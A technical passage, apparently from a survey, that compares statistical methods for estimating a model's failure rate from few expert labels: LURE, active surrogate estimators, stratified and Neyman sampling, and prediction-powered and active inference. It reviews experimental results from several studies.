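Liu and colleagues prefer strata to LURE because all outputs in a stratum share the same weight, so a surrogate's mistake about one prompt distorts the estimate less. In the example with Neyman allocation, an unexpected failure outside the suspicious group adds 0.45 points to the estimate, whereas one badly misjudged prompt could add 25 points to an unprotected LURE estimate. Mixing uniform selection into LURE narrows this gap but does not close it.

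### Averaging the surrogate's predictions

The evaluator could also drop the weights and use the surrogate itself as the estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, propose training it on the labels and averaging its predictions over the whole pool. For safety labels, the active surrogate estimator (ASE) is

$$\hat p_{\text{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar p(x_i)$$

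where $\bar p(x_i)$ is the predicted probability that output $i$ is unsafe, averaged over the posterior draws. The labels affect the estimate only by improving these predictions, so the evaluator doesn't need selection probabilities and may always grade the prompt with the highest score.

The score designed for this purpose is the expected weighted disagreement (XWED), which weights each possible label's contribution to the EIG by its loss. With a loss of 1 for an unsafe label and 0 for a safe one, only the unsafe terms remain:

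$$\mathrm{XWED}(x) = -\bar p(x)\log_2 \bar p(x) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s(x)\log_2 p_s(x)$$

The disputed output scores zero again, this time with good reason, because the surrogate already predicts 0.5 for it and the estimate uses that prediction directly. The unfamiliar prompt from the earlier table scores 0.27 bits, half its EIG.

XWED also gives higher scores to possible failures among outputs that look safe. A prompt scores 0.16 bits if most draws give 0.01 and one in twenty gives 0.9, but only 0.05 bits if most draws give 0.99 and one in twenty gives 0.1. The EIG is 0.20 bits in both cases. This preference would help someone searching for failures, but it has no clear justification when estimating a rate, because the draws disagree equally in both cases and either error would shift the estimate by the same amount. Like EIG, the score also doesn't account for how many similar prompts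 the pool contains, so it can waste labels on prompts unlike the rest. Directly measuring how much a label reduces the variance of the pool's failure rate, as the c-optimality formula does, avoids both problems.

ASE has advantages when labels are noisy. For the 500 disputed outputs, an accurate surrogate adds the correct 2.5 points with no sampling error, whereas a stratified estimate with 100 labels on them would have an error of about 0.25 points from that group alone. ASE also makes better use than LURE of a surrogate that improves during grading. Each refit in ASE revises the predictions for every output, including those graded first, but in LURE a badly chosen probability from an early round permanently fixes that label's weight.

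Using a surrogate biases the estimate. Kossen and colleagues divide the error into three parts, which come from the limited size of the pool, the kinds of pattern the surrogate can represent, and imperfect training. The first part disappears when the goal is to estimate the failure rate on the pool itself. They expect training to cause most of the remaining error if the surrogate is a flexible neural network. A logistic regression on embeddings can also have a large error from patterns it can't represent.

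Suppose the surrogate predicts the suspicious group's failure rate correctly but is wrong about the other 9,000 outputs. If it predicts 0.5% for them instead of 0.2%, ASE is 0.27 percentage points too high, still less than the typical error of 0.40 points under Neyman allocation. At 0.65%, the two errors are about equal, and at 1% the bias is 0.72 points, about as large as the standard error from random sampling. The evaluator would struggle to tell a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.65%, because 200 labels on those outputs would contain an average of 0.4 failures at the lower rate and 1.3 at the higher. ASE has no standard error that would reveal the problem either, since the spread of the surrogate's draws reflects only the uncertainty that the surrogate can represent.

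The choice between LURE and ASE therefore depends mainly on the surrogate. Berrada and colleagues made LURE their default because their surrogate was a language model that had seen a few labelled examples and that they never updated. With LURE, a crude surrogate leads to poor selection and a larger variance, which the evaluator can at least partly measure. With ASE, the surrogate's errors also directly affect the reported failure rate. ASE is more attractive when the budget is very small and the evaluator has good reason to trust the surrogate, for example because it accurately predicted expert labels on a random sample from the same pool. Labels from an earlier target model are weaker evidence, since the new model may fail on different prompts.

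An evaluator can also keep the weights and use predictions only to reduce variance, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do. Bad predictions then make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

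## What active testing experiments found

Researchers usually test these methods on datasets that are already fully labeled. They hide the labels, let the method choose a few hundred to reveal, and compare its estimate with the true average. Repeating this many times with different random choices shows how large the error usually is. A method that cuts the squared error by 32% compared with random selection is as accurate with 400 labels as random selection is with about 590.

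Most of the experiments test models that classify images or text. In these experiments, a label is the correct class, and the loss measures how far the target's answer was from it. In safety grading, the label is itself the loss, so the surrogate has to predict which answers experts would call unsafe. That may well be harder than predicting whether a film review is favourable.

### Image classifiers

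Early experiments found large savings in labels. In 2021, Kossen and colleagues estimated the loss of neural networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), using pools of 1,000 images. The surrogate was an ensemble of networks like the target, trained once on the same data. Active testing with LURE needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The savings on CIFAR-10 were similar when the researchers estimated accuracy, which is closer to a safety label than loss is because it counts each image only as right or wrong.

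These surrogates had learned from about 50,000 labelled images of the same kind as the test images. Another experiment used only 250 training images, and the choice of surrogate then mattered much more. A network that selected test images by its own uncertainty did worse than random selection. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, did best. It took little compute to retrain, and its mistakes differed from the network's, so it could flag images on which the network was confidently wrong.

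In 2022, Kossen and colleagues tested their surrogate-based estimator, ASE, in a harder setting. The target model was trained on 2,000 handwritten digits with no sevens, but the test pool of 60,000 digits included them. With its own selection score, XWED, ASE's estimates had a lower error than those from LURE or random selection. LURE's error occasionally jumped when it picked an ambiguous or mislabelled digit.

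This experiment also tested EIG for the surrogate's parameters. With ASE, EIG did better than random selection, but its error fell much more slowly than XWED's at first and matched it only later. With LURE, sampling in proportion to EIG was no better than random selection. In the 2021 paper, EIG had also done worse than predictive entropy.

In another result from 2022, ASE with a frozen surrogate used no test labels on the three image datasets and was still far more accurate than LURE with 50. The surrogate had been trained on 40,000 labels from the same distribution, which was enough to predict the target's average loss. When the researchers froze the surrogate in the experiment with the missing sevens, both methods did poorly. An evaluator who starts with 40 safety labels for a new target model is in a situation much closer to the missing-sevens experiment.

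Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report that their method has lower errors than existing methods on image classification and tabular data. They keep LURE's weights but subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of an easily computed prediction from each loss, after centring the predictions so that they average to zero over the pool. The best multiple reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between LURE's estimate and the correction. Under random selection, this reduction would be 21% for the invented judge from the first section, which misses 30% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. They suggest $\lambda = 1$ for a strong predictor and $\lambda = 1/2$ as a cautious choice. With this judge, $\lambda = 1/2$ would reduce the variance by 14%, but $\lambda = 1$ would increase it by 78%, because the judge's verdicts vary more than the experts' labels.

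### Text classification with a frozen surrogate

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues therefore put 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it, so it had to process each item in the pool only once. The targets were Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 4 billion, either with examples in their own prompts or without. (All are weak by the standards of late 2026.)

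The five tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), separate subjective from objective sentences, judge the tone of financial news, detect hate speech on a white-supremacist forum, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The MMLU prompts had room for only five examples.

Active testing reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random selection across the first four tasks, four Llama-2 targets, two surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. The researchers describe 25% to 50% as typical and 80% as the upper end. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct label. A confident mistake can have hundreds of times the loss of a confident correct answer, so finding the high-loss items can help a lot. The reduction might be smaller if the experiments measured only the share of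 wrong answers.

Small surrogates were often good enough. The 7-billion-parameter Llama worked for a target ten times its size, and so did Gemma-3. But surrogates that were too weak did not help. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, and selection based on it did no better than random selection. For the strongest target on MMLU, the two Llama surrogates gave squared errors 30% and 40% higher than random selection did at 400 labels. A 40% larger error is equivalent to losing more than a quarter of the labels, though Berrada and colleagues call such failures graceful.

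ASE was less reliable than LURE. It did well on hate speech with the strongest target, but did significantly worse than LURE in the other comparisons. Because the surrogate never changed, ASE's estimate stayed the same however many labels were collected, so its good result on hate speech could have been luck.

Detecting hate speech is the task most like safety grading, and only 11% of the sentences in the dataset count as hateful. The table shows the change in squared error relative to random selection when 400 labels were used.

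| Target | Accuracy | Llama-2 7B surrogate | Llama-2 70B surrogate | Gemma-3 4B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, no examples | 11.4% | +7% | −9% | −3% |
| Llama-2 70B, no examples | 84.2% | −50% | −68% | −57% |
| Llama-2 7B, with examples | 89.3% | −10% | −35% | −20% |
| Llama-2 70B, with examples | 90.2% | +4% | +3% | −4% |

The gain nearly disappears for the best target. Even that target is barely more accurate than always answering "no hate", which would be right 89% of the time, so its remaining mistakes were probably hard for any of these surrogates to predict. Gains might be similarly small for an evaluator whose surrogate is no better than the target at recognizing harm.

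### Mislabelled film reviews

The worst failure came on the film reviews, when the target was the 70-billion-parameter Llama with its examples and the surrogate was the same model. At 400 labels the squared error was 3.4 times that of random selection. The researchers examined the reviews with the highest target loss. The target had given the recorded label a probability below 0.7% for 45 of the 10,000 reviews in the pool, and 75% of those labels were wrong. For 136 reviews the probability was below 5%, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Removing the 45 reviews reduced the problem, and removing all 136 eliminated it.

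LURE's arithmetic explains how so few labels could cause so much error. The 136 reviews make up 1.4% of the pool but more than a quarter of the target's total loss. A surrogate that classifies one of these reviews correctly predicts no loss on it, so the method rarely picks it. Berrada and colleagues set a minimum selection probability of a tenth of the uniform one. But if all 136 reviews were at that minimum, 58% of runs with 400 labels would pick none of them, and their estimates of the loss would be too low. A run that picked one could give it a weight of about 10. If its loss were 5, that review alone would add 0.125 to the estimate, when the true value is 0.18.

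The 7-billion-parameter surrogate did slightly better than random selection on the same target. Berrada and colleagues see this as a possible argument for weaker surrogates, but it may be more of an argument for surrogates that differ from the target. When the target served as its own surrogate, both had the same weights and the same examples in their prompts, so their predictions could not differ. That pairing still cut the squared error by 44% on the financial news dataset, which contained only sentences on which all 16 annotators had agreed.

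Expert safety labels contain mistakes too. Suppose an expert marks a harmless reply as unsafe after the surrogate had confidently predicted it was safe. Even with the uniform mixing described earlier, that one label could raise the estimated failure rate from 2% to 4.5%. Filtering out surprising labels is a poor remedy. About 45 of the 136 removed reviews had correct labels, so the target had misclassified them, and removing them made the target look better than it was. In a safety evaluation, filtering would remove the failures that the judge and the surrogate both missed. It would be better to have a second expert grade every output that carries a large weight, whether the first label was safe or unsafe. Rechecking only the unsafe ones would bias the estimated failure rate downward.

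### Judging the error from one run

An evaluator runs active testing only once, so they cannot see how much the estimate would vary between runs. To estimate this variation, Berrada and colleagues use a bootstrap that resamples the weighted losses. In their introduction, they report that the approximate 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. In their results, the figure is about 94% for a strong majority of runs once there are at least 100 labels. They do not explain the difference, but the two figures are compatible if the lower one also covers smaller samples, where the bootstrap was less accurate, and the cases where it failed.

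Both figures describe an interval for the mean squared error, and neither measures how often an interval for the loss itself would contain the true loss. An evaluator who wants to report a failure rate "between 1% and 3%" needs an interval for the loss.

The bootstrap also uses only the collected labels. A run on the film reviews that happened to pick none of the mislabelled ones would give too low an estimate, and probably too small an estimated error. If none of an evaluator's 400 labels is unsafe, every resample has a failure rate of zero, so the estimated error is also zero.

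### Generated answers

Liu and colleagues tried active testing on models that write out a full reply, whereas Berrada and colleagues' target models chose from a short list of answers. They used MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro (3,000 and 12,032 academic questions), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMBench (4,329 questions about images). The surrogate was a smaller model from the target's family, such as GPT-5.4 Nano for GPT-5.4. A program extracted the final answer from each reply and compared it with the answer key.

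The first experiments kept LURE and sampled questions by the surrogate's predictive entropy, averaged over the words of its reply. With 100 labels, this did not beat random selection on any of the four benchmarks. There are two likely reasons. This entropy also counts differences in phrasing, so a model can seem uncertain when it is only choosing between two ways to say the same thing. Current models are also overconfident, which narrows the range of scores.

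The researchers then switched to semantic entropy, which measured how much the surrogate's final answers varied when it answered each question ten times. LURE still failed to beat random selection, so they blamed the weights, which amplify the effect of any question on which the surrogate is sure and the target is not. They think a better measure of uncertainty does not help because these mismatches are systematic.

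The diagnosis is plausible, but the selection rule may also have contributed to the problem. A question that gets the same answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, while one with nine matching answers and one different answer has 0.47 bits. If the target gets 5% of the first kind wrong and 10% of the second, the best rule for LURE would pick a question of the second kind only 1.4 times as often as one of the first. Sampling by entropy would almost never pick the first kind unless every question had a minimum probability of being chosen.

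Differences in how the studies summarized error may also explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. Berrada and colleagues reported the median squared error over runs, which largely ignores the occasional run in which a heavily weighted label causes a large error. Liu and colleagues averaged over 3,000 runs, so those runs counted in full. The average is the safer guide for someone who will do the evaluation once.

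The paper's own method uses stratified sampling instead of LURE. It puts the questions with zero semantic entropy in one stratum and divides the rest into four strata of equal size. Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which is unknown, so the method approximates it using the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than under random selection. The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

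| Benchmark | Random selection | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. For an evaluator with 400 labels at $42 each, that would be about 92 labels or $3,800.

On MMLU-Redux, the researchers also compared ways of dividing the labels among the strata. Averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size reduced the squared error by 8.6%, approximate Neyman allocation by 16.3%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations by 17.2%. Better guesses of the standard deviations would have added very little. Differences of a few points in these simulations may be noise, because with 100 labels the approximate version beat the exact one by five points, which should happen only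 by chance.

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose questions with checkable answers so that grading errors would not obscure the comparison. MMLU-Redux is a cleaned-up version of MMLU. They describe the savings in terms of expert labels, but no expert graded a reply, and label errors like those in the film reviews were unlikely. For this reason, they name open-ended replies as an unsolved problem.

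### Medical questions turned into statements

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) kept LURE but changed the form of the questions. Their target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 500 questions about biomedical abstracts (PubMedQA), 1,273 from medical licensing exams (MedQA) and 616 from school science tests. The target's uncertainty is hard to compare across multiple-choice questions because each has different options. The method therefore takes the target's second choice, has GPT-4o turn it into a statement, and asks the target whether the statement is true.

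The best of nine selection rules had an error about 40% lower than random selection across the three datasets, for budgets from 5% to 50% of the pool. Sampling by plain entropy had an error 88% higher than random selection, and 4.5 times as large on PubMedQA. All five rules tested on PubMedQA without the rewriting step did worse than random selection.

The winning rule scores a question by the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the answers "true" and "false". The published formula gives more weight to confident answers, although Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues present it as a way to give less weight to deceptively confident ones. It gives 1 bit to an even split and 3.3 bits to an answer with 99% confidence, whereas plain entropy gives 1 and 0.08 bits. The rule may have won because it selected more confident mistakes, or because its selection probabilities stayed closer to uniform and kept the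 weights small.

The rule may also have done best by chance. The results are averages of ten runs, and an average of ten squared errors can easily be off by 45%. Averaging over budgets reduces this noise somewhat, but errors at neighbouring budgets come largely from the same labels. A 40% advantage for the best of nine rules is therefore weak evidence.

The rewriting also changes the target's task. The target was right on 64% of the rewritten exam questions and 59% of the originals, so even a perfect estimate of its accuracy on one set would be five points off for the other. The rewriting has no obvious equivalent in safety grading, where the evaluator needs to know how the target behaves on prompts as users would write them.

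A side experiment supports Liu and colleagues' diagnosis. When the method picked a random cluster of similar questions and then sampled within it by entropy, some selection probabilities became tiny. On PubMedQA, replacing LURE's weighted estimate with a plain average cut the error by two-thirds, even though the plain average is biased. On the science questions, the weighted estimate was more accurate.

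### Finding the best of several models

A developer may care more about which of several models fails least than about any one model's failure rate. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) apply EIG to this question in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, treating the identity of the best model as the unknown. Each label raises the estimated probability that a model is the best if its answer resembles the reference answer.

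Computing the exact expected information gain (EIG) would require summing over every possible reference answer, so the method uses an approximation. It picks the query on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers, because a label can hardly separate two models that answer in nearly the same way.

The experiments used stored answers from 156 models on 23 combinations of task and metric, including summarisation, translation, mathematics and question answering. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per combination, each drawing 200 to 1,000 queries, and counted the labels needed before a method found the best model in every simulation. Their method needed 14.9% (Russian–English translation) to 81.8% (news summaries) fewer labels than the strongest of five other rules. The strongest other rule was usually one that picks queries on which all the models disagree, and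 it performed better than their method early on in 6 of the 23 combinations.

This is the clearest success for an EIG rule in this literature, but the aim was to identify the best model, not to estimate how good it is. Durmazkeser and colleagues compare the models by their plain average scores on the selected queries, which can identify the best model but may not fairly estimate its performance. They also assume reliable reference answers and leave out noisy or biased feedback. To be used for safety, the rule would need a different measure of similarity. Two refusals in different words are equally safe, but a measure of shared wording would count them as a disagreement worth an expert's time.

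### Robots, and the record of the selection rules

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,331 trials of a physical robot on three tasks, with variations in the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. The aim was to predict how well the robot would do in every configuration, which resembles the aim of learning where failures come from. The selection rules included EIG for the surrogate's parameters and EPIG, the version aimed at predictions. With a budget of 100 trials, active selection typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random selection, but three physical factors are far easier to model than the content of a prompt.

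| Study | Task | Selection rule | Compared with | Gain | Source of labels | EIG tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues, 2021 | Image classification | Expected loss, with LURE | Random | Half to three-quarters fewer labels | Dataset | Yes, worse than entropy |
| Kossen and colleagues, 2022 | Image classification | XWED, with ASE | Random and LURE | Lower error than both | Dataset | Yes, slower than XWED |
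| Berrada and colleagues | Text classification | Expected loss, with LURE | Random | 32% lower squared error (median) | Dataset | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Generated answers | Approximate Neyman allocation | Random | 15% to 28% fewer labels | Answer keys | No |
| Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Medical and science questions | Cross-entropy with an even split, with LURE | Random | 40% lower error, ten runs | Answer keys | No |
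| Durmazkeser and colleagues | Finding the best model | Approximate EIG | Strongest of five rules | 15% to 82% fewer labels | Reference answers | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | Robot tasks | Several, including EIG and EPIG | Random | 20% to 40% fewer trials | Physical trials | Yes |

EIG did well when the aim was to learn something, such as which model is best, and poorly when LURE was used to estimate average loss from the chosen labels. No study in the table was designed to test D-optimality. Liao and colleagues came closest, since one of their rules picks the configuration with the most uncertain prediction. For a Gaussian process with fixed settings and constant noise, this is the same as maximising the determinant one step at a time. Frauen and colleagues also derive a D-optimal rule for human labels but focus on the variance rule described earlier.

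## Whether adaptive selection beats simple stratified sampling

Most of those experiments compared active testing with random selection. But an evaluator who already has a judge score for every output could use stratified sampling, which means grouping the outputs by score and labeling a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. This needs no surrogate, no refitting and only one round of grading. If it provides most of the benefit available from the scores, a gain over random selection is weak evidence for adaptive methods.

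### Correcting with scores and sampling with scores

A judge score can also correct the estimate after the experts have finished. The modern form of this correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It takes the average judge score over the whole pool and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the graded outputs:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A}(y_i - g_i)$$

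Here $g_i$ is the judge score of output $i$, between 0 and 1, and $A$ is a random sample of $n$ graded outputs. For the hypothetical judge from the first section, the first term is 4.3% and the second averages −2.3 percentage points, so the estimate averages the true 2%.

This removes the bias but can add noise. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the noise by multiplying every judge score by a weight $b$, estimated from the labels. When $b = 0$ the judge scores have no effect, and $b = 1$ gives the formula above. The best weight is the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. For the invented judge it is 0.32, which gives the 21% reduction in variance mentioned earlier.

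Stratified sampling achieves the same 21% reduction in variance without a correction. The judge flags 434 outputs, of which 140 are unsafe, and passes 9,566, of which 60 are unsafe. Sampling the two groups in proportion to their size fixes the share of flagged outputs in the sample, and the correction could only have removed error caused by chance variation in that share. Every output in a group has the same score, so a correction adds nothing after stratification. It could still help a little if the scores were on a finer scale and varied within each group.

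Active statistical inference (ASI), which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2024, also uses the scores to decide what experts grade. It flips a separate weighted coin for each output and estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat p_{\text{ASI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i + (y_i - g_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of grading output $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the coin selects it and 0 otherwise. On average $\xi_i/\pi_i$ equals 1, so the judge scores cancel and the estimate has no bias, however bad the judge. Its variance over the coin flips is

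$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - g_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

The best $\pi_i$ is therefore proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this square root is $\sqrt{g_i(1-g_i)}$, the same quantity that Neyman allocation uses for a group. An output certain to be unsafe needs no label, because the judge score already counts it as unsafe.

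As with LURE, an overconfident judge can give some prompts tiny selection probabilities and therefore enormous weights. To guard against this, Zrnic and Candès mix in uniform selection. A later version, robust ASI, uses a pilot (a first batch of labels) to set how far the probabilities move towards uniform.

### Ten groups as the standard to beat

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, from October 2026, compares these methods with a stratified reference that uses the same scores. The researchers replayed existing human judgements, giving each method only the labels for the items it selected. Three datasets (AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3) record which of two responses people preferred. Two judge models and four quantities to estimate gave eight comparisons across these datasets. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, covers 19 systems that each answered the same 1,000 questions.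 Its labels are yes or no, like safety labels, and record whether the evidence a system cited supports its answer.

The reference method sorts the outputs into ten groups by score, samples from each group in proportion to its size and takes a weighted average of the human labels. Where a dataset had natural categories, such as coding and general questions, the researchers made ten groups within each category. The budget was a quarter of each pool, or 250 labels per question-answering system. The table shows how much the mean squared error (MSE) changed when they varied this method.

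| Departure from the reference | Eight preference comparisons | 19 question-answering systems |
|---|---|---|
| No score groups | 7% to 62% higher | 48% to 196% higher |
| Best fixed linear correction added | 1.0% to 3.5% lower | 1.5% to 5.3% lower |
| Correction fitted to the sampled labels | 0.1% to 0.5% higher | 2.5% lower to 0.4% higher |
| Labels allocated by judge uncertainty | 7.1% lower to 3.9% higher | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher |
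| Robust ASI | 6% to 32% higher | 17% lower to 35% higher |

Grouping by score made a large difference by itself. Shuffling the scores at random removed the benefit, so it came from the information in the scores and not from having groups.

Adding a correction to the score groups helped little. The best fixed linear correction lowered the MSE by only 1.00% to 5.27%, even though its weights came from the complete human labels, which no evaluator would have. Weights fitted to the sampled labels lowered it even less, and giving each group its own fitted weight raised the MSE by up to 9%. On the preference data, a fitted correction without score groups cut the MSE by 5% to 38%, and score groups without a correction cut it by 7% to 38%. Combining the two helps little because both use the same information, as in the example of the yes-or-no judge.

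### When the judge is sure and people are not

Unequal allocation also uses the judge's scores to predict where human labels vary most. For yes-or-no labels, the predicted standard deviation of a group with average score $\bar g_h$ is $\sqrt{\bar g_h(1-\bar g_h)}$. The researchers used Neyman's formula to convert these predictions into label counts. This allocation lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

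The largest reduction was for a system whose human labels did not vary in its five lowest-scoring groups. Proportional sampling assigns half the labels to those groups. Allocating labels by the judge's scores moved most of them to groups where they were useful.

The largest increase came from the case mentioned earlier, in which scores of almost 1 cut the highest-scoring group's allocation from 25 labels to 5. The allocation depended on how often the judge was wrong about this group, and people had accepted only 77% of its answers. The standard deviation of their labels was 0.42, not far below the maximum of 0.5. The group contains 100 answers, so its contribution to the variance is proportional to $1/n_h - 1/100$, where $n_h$ is the number of labels it receives. Going from 25 labels to 5 multiplies that contribution by 6.3.

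Making the judge less confident, by rescaling its probabilities so that a score of 0.8 became about 0.67, lowered the MSE in 20 of 27 cases. Rescaling in the other direction, from 0.8 to 0.94, raised it in 26. Less confident scores also moved the allocation closer to proportional in 25 of the 27 cases, which may explain the benefit better than any improvement in the scores' accuracy.

An evaluator can get similar protection by averaging the two allocations. Each group then gets at least half of its proportional share, so its contribution to the variance at most roughly doubles. In the failure case, the group would have received 15 labels, and its contribution would have grown by a factor of 1.9 instead of 6.3.

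### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A pilot might show where labels vary if the judge cannot. The researchers put about a fifth of the budget into a proportional pilot and used its labels to allocate the rest. The result depended heavily on how they combined the pilot labels with the later ones.

Pooling all the labels in each group and averaging them gives a biased estimate of the unsafe rate when the pilot results influenced how many labels each group received. Suppose 2% of a group's outputs are unsafe. The evaluator grades a pilot sample of 20, stops if all are safe, and grades 180 more otherwise. All 20 are safe 67% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. In the remaining cases the estimate averages 2.4%, so the overall average is 0.8%, less than half the true rate. In the replays, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points.

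An unbiased alternative uses each pilot label only for its own prompt and estimates the rest of the group from the later sample. This gives the pilot labels too little weight, which raised the MSE by about 19% even when allocation was proportional throughout.

With pooling, the learned allocation beat the proportional reference on 14 of 19 question-answering systems despite the bias. But an allocation based on judge scores alone, which needs no pilot, beat the learned one on all 19. Averaging the two gave the best results, with a lower MSE than the score-based allocation on 17 systems and a median reduction of 7.4%. On the preference data, the same average helped in only one of eight comparisons. A second round of grading therefore gives a modest and unreliable improvement, at least with budgets of this size.

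### Choosing individual outputs

Robust ASI is closer to the active testing methods in earlier sections because it assigns a probability to each output. To test its selection rule fairly, the researchers built a control with the same pilot and estimator but uniform selection. Robust ASI had a lower MSE than this control for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it had a lower MSE than the stratified reference for only four.

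Both results are correct, but they come from different comparisons. The control shows that choosing uncertain outputs is better than choosing at random within that procedure. However, the whole procedure is usually worse than the reference, which uses ten groups and a weighted average. The original form of ASI, with a cap on spending, beat the reference for seven systems. Robust ASI did not beat it in any of the eight preference comparisons.

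Different label counts could explain part of the difference, because robust ASI controls only the expected number of labels. It used more than 250 labels in about 48% of runs. When the researchers compared it with stratified samples of the same actual size, it still beat them on only four systems. An evaluator with a fixed contract for 400 labels would also have to stop robust ASI early, which changes the selection probabilities that the estimate relies on.

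The researchers then ran LURE inside the ten groups, keeping the proportional allocation. Its MSE was between 4.8% lower and 2.2% higher than with uniform sampling within the groups. The grouping already captured most of the useful information in the scores, so selecting individual outputs could add little. A surrogate that also used information beyond the judge score, such as the prompt's embedding, might reduce the error more.

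### Intervals and rankings

The standard 95% interval for a failure rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and over many repetitions it should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With the pilot-based allocation and pooled labels, the intervals contained it only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. The mixture of learned and score-based allocations, which had the best MSE, achieved 88% to 94%, and an allocation fixed in advance from the scores achieved 94% to 95%.

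Bias explains only some of this. The researchers also tried an estimator that was unbiased and had an unbiased variance estimate, but its intervals still covered the truth only 85% to 93% of the time. Although the variance estimates were right on average, their median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, because a few very large estimates balanced many small ones. Most intervals were therefore too narrow. When the researchers used the true variance instead, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

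Fixed allocations can also produce intervals that miss the true value too often. With 100 labels, the score-based allocation's intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time for the system with the overconfident top group. A group with two or five labels can easily show no variation by chance.

Allocating labels by judge uncertainty also identified the best system less often than proportional sampling did, even though it improved the estimates for most systems. With 250 labels per system, it lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best one in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%. The best system happened to be one for which this allocation raised the MSE, by 51%.

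Comparisons also depend on how errors move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_j - \hat p_k) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_j) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_j, \hat p_k)$$

If experts grade two models' answers to the same questions, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so its effect partly cancels in the difference between them. Allocating labels separately for each model leaves fewer shared questions, so less of the effect cancels. Optimising the sample for each model could therefore make a comparison of several models' failure rates less precise.

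### Studies that report larger gains

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include the price of the judge. They ask how many outputs to judge and what share to send to experts for a given total cost. If the share is the same for every output, the best one is

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_y}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)-\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2]}}$$

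where $c_g$ is the cost of a judge score and $c_y$ the cost of an expert label. The formula applies only if the judge's mean squared error is less than $c_y/(c_y+c_g)$ times the variance of the labels. Otherwise, experts should grade everything and the evaluator should ignore the judge.

The invented judge fails this test because its error rate of 3.5% exceeds the variance of the labels, which is only 0.0196. Replacing its verdicts with the actual failure rates of the two groups, 32% for flagged outputs and 0.6% for the others, would reduce the squared error to 0.0154. At $42 per label and a tenth of a cent per judge score, an evaluator following the formula would then send 0.9% of outputs to experts. The budget of $16,700 would cover about 42,000 outputs, four times as many as the pool contains. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of outputs and leave finite datasets to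 future work. With a fixed pool and such a cheap judge, the evaluator should run the judge on every output and spend the rest of the budget on labels.

Their active policy varies the share of expensive labels with the cheap judge's expected error. On Chatbot Arena comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, it reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using only expensive labels. The policy's settings came from comparisons of other models, and the expensive labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people. The cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so it probably agreed with them more than most judges agree with experts.

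The study's baselines were expensive labels alone and a fixed random share with the judge correction. The fixed share already achieved most of the saving. Choosing outputs actively added fairly little on both Chatbot Arena and AttributedQA, except when the researchers kept only the outputs the cheap judge was most and least certain about. These comparisons did not include a stratified baseline. In the October 2026 replays, score groups alone cut the MSE by 32% to 66% on AttributedQA, so a stratified sample might have achieved much of the saving too.

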